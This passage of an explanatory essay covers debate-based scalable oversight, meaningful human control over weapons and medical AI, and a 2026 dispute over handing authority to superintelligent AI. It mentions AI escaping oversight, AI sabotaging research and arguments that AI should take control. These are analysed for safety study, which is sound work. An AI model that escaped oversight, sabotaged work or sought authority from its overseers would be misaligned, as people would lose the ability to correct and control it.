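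Even a low failure rate adds up over many generations of AI. If each new generation has an independent 5% chance of permanently escaping oversight, the chance that oversight survives 14 generations is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

Companies may not yet rely on such methods. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

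### Arguments too long to search

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong, but debate can fail if the honest side knows an argument contains a mistake and can't find it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem when people debated physics questions before human judges, and they had no solution.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. An honest debater can prove that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest one says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and that is much harder than proving they exist. A judge could probably spot the dishonest argument here, because the two arguments look so different. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to distinguish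 a long sound argument from a long one with a hidden mistake.

Random checks don't help much. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 9,500.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later reduced the problem with a theoretical design for debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent has vastly more. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people could judge, and that argument may be far too long.

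*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic a different task. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the critic, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the mistake, Alice can't do this reliably, and she loses. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the first version of the main theorem.

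The corrected theorem guarantees that an honest Bob, using about as much computation as Alice, can win on average against a false argument. But Alice can be sure of winning with a true argument only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. For example, an argument might depend on 100 independent claims all being true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, it has only a 37% chance. Few judges could tell 99.9% from 99%. The method rejects such arguments even when they are correct, so people would be safer but would lose some true answers.

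Some knowledge may not come with an argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often rightly confident because of long experience, although they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. There was no such argument for the answers of the network that recognised a patient's sex from a retinal photograph either. People trusted it because they could compare its answers with the patients' records, which is possible only when someone eventually learns the right answer.

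### Questions that no check can settle

A judge does not always need to understand the words in an argument. Irving and colleagues give an example from abstract algebra in which someone who has never heard of a "functor" can still see that a conclusion follows from three statements about functors. This works when the reasoning follows formal rules. It is much less clear that people could judge informal reasoning that uses concepts they lack, or weigh many weak pieces of evidence that cannot simply be added together.

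A check also needs a question with a definite meaning. People had to read the formal statement and agree that it was the right one before the computer's check of the Riemann proof could mean anything. "Is this plan safe?" is much vaguer. People can replace it with narrower questions, such as whether a dam will survive a five-metre flood, but the answers won't cover dangers that nobody thought to ask about.

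Debate can correct mistakes of fact in value judgements, as it did when the holidaymaker who wanted to go to Bali had forgotten about the passport. But once both sides agree on the facts, there may be no right answer to whether a warm beach is better than a glacier, or whether a safer city is worth less privacy. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning. A verdict would then show which side the judge preferred, and another judge could reasonably disagree.

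Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that nobody can answer the question. This would be better than a confident falsehood, but judges have to decide how readily to accept the argument. Debate would be useless if debaters could always win by pleading ignorance, but they would have to invent answers if judges never accepted it.

Long-term effects are also difficult because today's judge can't see what a policy will have done in 50 years. As Irving and colleagues note, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters can split a simulation of the future into ever shorter periods, as Alice and Bob split the range of numbers, but this works only if nothing in the simulation depends on chance. If a simulation included twenty heads in a row, a one-in-a-million result, a judge who checked any single toss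 would find nothing wrong with it.

Whether such gaps in checking are acceptable depends on what the AI is doing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI that does research inside a company from sabotaging its work. They would need evidence that the AI had become good at debate, that being good at debate made it mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that its work could tolerate some errors. Research can tolerate a false result if the company can repeat the experiment, but nobody can undo a decision to release a new organism or start a war.

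## Meaningful human control over consequential decisions

When nobody can undo a mistake, an obvious safeguard is to have the AI recommend and a person decide. This protects people only if the person does more than sign off on the recommendation. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard that requires people's reasons and responsibility, not just their formal approval, to govern what a system does.

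### A term from the debate on weapons

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. An early use is in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons. The paper argued that international law should require meaningful human control over each attack. Article 36 uses the term to mean that people must reason about the law and morality of that particular attack. A general who switches on a weapon and leaves it to find targets for a week would not meet this requirement.

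In the same year, the UN investigator Christof Heyns urged countries to "retain meaningful control over weapons of war" and to suspend work on lethal robots. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*, Britain was the only one of 26 countries to reply that existing law was enough.

As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the control might then apply to a whole weapon system, to its critical functions or to each attack. For example, a ship's crew may control a missile defence system by turning it on when they enter dangerous waters, although nobody chooses which missiles it shoots down.

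### Responding to reasons and answering for results

Diplomats agreed on the phrase more easily than on its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a definition that engineers could design for. They adapted a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, and arrived at two necessary conditions:

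- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

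Suppose a commander wants to destroy an arms depot, but not if children are nearby. A weapon tracks that reason only if it would hold its fire when children were there, so it must be able to detect them. Good results so far don't prove that it can. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and seemed never to make a mistake. It was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

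Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and well-meaning. The programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. This is one form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a system does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

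The reasons that guide a system need not be its operator's. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws even if its passenger would rather speed. Meaningful control also does not make a decision good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is guilty because she has this kind of control.

People who disagree about ethics will also disagree about which reasons are "relevant" for a system to track, and so about whether anyone controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Their conditions help most where people already agree on what the system is for.

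### Approval without control

An official who must approve every decision an AI makes about welfare benefits might receive one every 18 seconds and approve them all. Her reasons would make no difference to the outcome, because she would have approved the opposite decision just as quickly. The system might still meet both conditions for meaningful human control without her, if it applied the law correctly and someone in the department had tested it and taken responsibility for it. If nobody had, her approval would not make up for that. It would mainly give the department someone to blame, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for what they could not control is unfair and may also fail in court.

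On one account of meaningful human control, people can control a decision even when it is made too fast for anyone to review. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft that come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the system, although they can override it. Nobody approves the manoeuvre, but engineers know what the system responds to, and the pilot must make sure before take-off that it will let her do her job. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must make a decision shortly before each attack. On this account, that is not always necessary, because people can exercise control earlier, through design, testing and limits on use. They can also simplify the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists a lane of their own.

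Sudden price jumps in fast markets are a harder case. A trading firm may fully understand its own program and accept responsibility for it, but the jump results from many orders and cancellations together, a combination no single firm designed. Nobody is in a position to understand the combined effect, and that matters more here than speed.

A plan that nobody can explain may still meet the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and likely effects, but not every step of its reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, but they knew from experience what it did to patients. If an AI designed a drug that no chemist could explain, trials could give doctors the same kind of knowledge.

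Trials can't do this for a plan to reorganise a country's banks, because the country can carry it out only once. If no one could follow the reasoning behind the plan, no one would know its likely effects. The plan would also fail the tracking condition, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to be able to demonstrate and verify that a system responds to human reasons. Even if the plan responded to all the right reasons, nobody could distinguish it from one that resembled the wolf program. A minister could sign the plan and promise to take the blame, but would still not understand it.

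### A diagnostic test that doctors lost

Keeping people in control may also lead to worse decisions, if the AI decides better than they do. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system receives the facts about a patient in stages. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, which examinations matter and which tests to order, and who revise their hypotheses after each result.

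According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and 22% when they couldn't. On cases from an emergency department, the AI was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

The doctors were general practitioners and general internists, but a hospital would send such hard cases to specialists or a team. The gap of 47 percentage points therefore exaggerates the AI's lead over a good hospital. The 33-point gap on emergency cases is probably a better guide to ordinary practice. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the cases were simulations, so the study doesn't show whether patients would have done better. Microsoft has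 arranged a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

### When a doctor should overrule the AI

The study compared the AI with doctors, not with doctors who review the AI's answers and can overrule it. An invented example shows what might happen. Suppose the AI diagnoses 100 such cases and gets 83 right. A doctor then wrongly rejects 20% of the correct answers and repairs a quarter of the wrong ones. The number of correct diagnoses is

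83 − (0.20 × 83) + (0.25 × 17) = 83 − 16.6 + 4.25 ≈ 71

The doctor corrects about four errors and introduces about 17. The patients do far better than they would with the doctor alone, but worse than with the AI alone.

Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, f the share of its errors that the doctor repairs, and r the share of its correct answers that she rejects. Overruling helps only if

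r < f × (1 − p) / p

With these figures the limit is 0.25 × 0.17 / 0.83, or about 5%. If the AI were right in 95% of cases, the limit would fall to 1.3%, because she would have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. If doctors lost skill by relying on AI and fixed only 15% of its errors, the limit at today's accuracy would be about 3%.

A doctor who overruled the AI whenever she disagreed with it would far exceed the 5% limit. Doctors with reference books were right in 36 cases out of 100, while the AI was right in 83. Even if the AI was also right in all 36 of the doctor's correct cases, she would wrongly overrule it in the other 47 that it got right. She needs a better reason to overrule it than her own first opinion, such as a laboratory result that the AI wasn't given.

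When she and the AI disagree, she could also order a decisive test, such as a biopsy. In the example, there are about 21 cases in which they disagree and one of them is right. Testing those cases would keep the AI's 17 correct answers and add her four corrections, bringing the total to about 87. A weak checker can often test an answer that she could not have found, and here the power to order one more test would be worth more than the power to replace the answer. Testing would cost money and take time, and some questions have no decisive test.

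### What human approval is for

The score treats every error as equally bad and counts only errors of fact, so even if overruling usually lowers it, people should not necessarily stop.

Human review can be justified by the rare disasters it prevents, even if it makes results worse in most years. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a year in a chemical plant, and a supervisor needlessly blocks 1% of them at a cost of £10,000 each, or £1 million a year. Without her, the AI would cause a £100 million accident once every 20 years on average, which comes to £5 million a year. If she caught half of these accidents, she would save £2.5 million a year, more than twice the cost of her needless blocks. However, she would see only one such case in 200,000 decisions on average, and someone who has approved almost everything for years may well approve that one. Her review is most valuable if she looks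 for warning signs that engineers have already identified, and if the process can be stopped safely.

People can leave the technical judgement in a decision to an AI and still control the value judgement if they set the goal and choose among outcomes they understand. For example, an AI may be right that a 90-year-old patient has a cancer that surgery could remove. The patient still has to decide whether a few more years are worth the operation, and the accuracy of the diagnosis has no bearing on that choice.

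Accountability is the third purpose. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), on the UN weapons talks, is *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. A court can't punish a program, and an injured patient who wants an explanation or compensation needs a person or an organisation to turn to. Accountability doesn't require someone to approve each decision. A hospital could answer for its diagnostic AI as it does for its X-ray machines, by testing it, recording what it does and paying for any harm it causes. But if a person's signature protects managers from consequences, they will care more about getting signatures than about whether anyone reads the files.

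### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the best-known general duty of human oversight. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, including many AI medical devices and the systems that employers use to choose staff or banks use to judge borrowers. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

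These duties resemble the tracing condition, and an official who approves 200 decisions an hour would probably not satisfy them. The Act also requires overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It does not mention the opposite mistake of trusting the output too little, which caused the harm in the diagnostic example. A hospital could therefore comply fully and still get fewer diagnoses right than it would without the review.

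Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have made less progress on weapons, where the debate began. On 18 November 2026, during a week of talks in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to secure meaningful human control over armed force without further delay. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement.

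*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on 21 November countries at UN talks on AI weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified and that requires consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Stanciuc reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States.

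Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might fall short. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Activists say drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts. If armies adopt them widely before 2028, any rule would have to ban weapons that states already depend on, which is much harder than banning new ones.

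### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Four days later, a dispute about much wider powers became public. Citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees at the company think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, these employees reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control would be irrational or even unethical.

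Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

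Leaders of Anthropic's rivals spoke against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman's colleague Dean Ball called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

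Amodei answered the same day. Asked in effect whether he believed people should surrender their free will to AI, he wrote that "it's absurd to suggest that I do", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and held that no gain in efficiency or safety is worth the loss of self-determination. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its story.

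Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between governing society and completing a task. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) gives driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish as examples of tasks. Amodei thinks it "clearly desirable in many cases" for AI to do these alone. All three can meet the two conditions, since people choose the destination or the disease, can test the result and can take responsibility for it.

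The line between completing a task and governing is not always clear. An AI that decides one loan application completes a task. If the same AI decided every loan in a country, it would determine which towns grew and who could start a business, although nobody had voted to let it govern. Distributing resources, as the AI does in Amodei's essay, is also closer to governing than to driving a car, though the essay offered this as a possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. The term "human control" is also vague unless someone specifies which decisions it covers. Altman and Amodei both want people to stay in charge of society, and both sell systems that do a growing share of its work, so their stated positions differ less than the quarrel suggests.

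The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. People would then have lost control even though parliaments and boards still voted and machines had never formally taken charge, because nobody would understand enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

### Slowing development so that people can keep up

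One response is to slow AI down until people understand it better. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law for the leading companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Castro reports that the main worry is that AI systems that build their successors with little supervision could improve faster than people can control them or adapt.

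David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that an established company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. This charge fits the required assessments and tests better than it fits the wait, because the wait would most hold back the companies with the strongest models.

Competition between countries raises a harder objection. If only American companies waited, foreign competitors would catch up or pull ahead, and people would then have to understand systems built by less scrupulous developers. The open letter therefore asked for an international effort, but the talks in Geneva show how slowly governments agree even on weapons. Delay also does harm. If a stronger model would have found a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a month, about 3,000 people would die because of a 90-day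 wait, so the wait would be justified only if it prevented something worse.

It is also uncertain how much more people would understand after a wait. Two weeks after the release of the Riemann proof, mathematicians could still read its hard half only as code, and most AI results get far less attention. Suppose AI produces ten important results a month and people can understand four, so the backlog grows by six a month. During a three-month stop, people would work through 12, which is only two months' growth, and the backlog would start growing again when the stop ended. To keep up permanently, people would have to understand results faster or AI would have to produce them more slowly.
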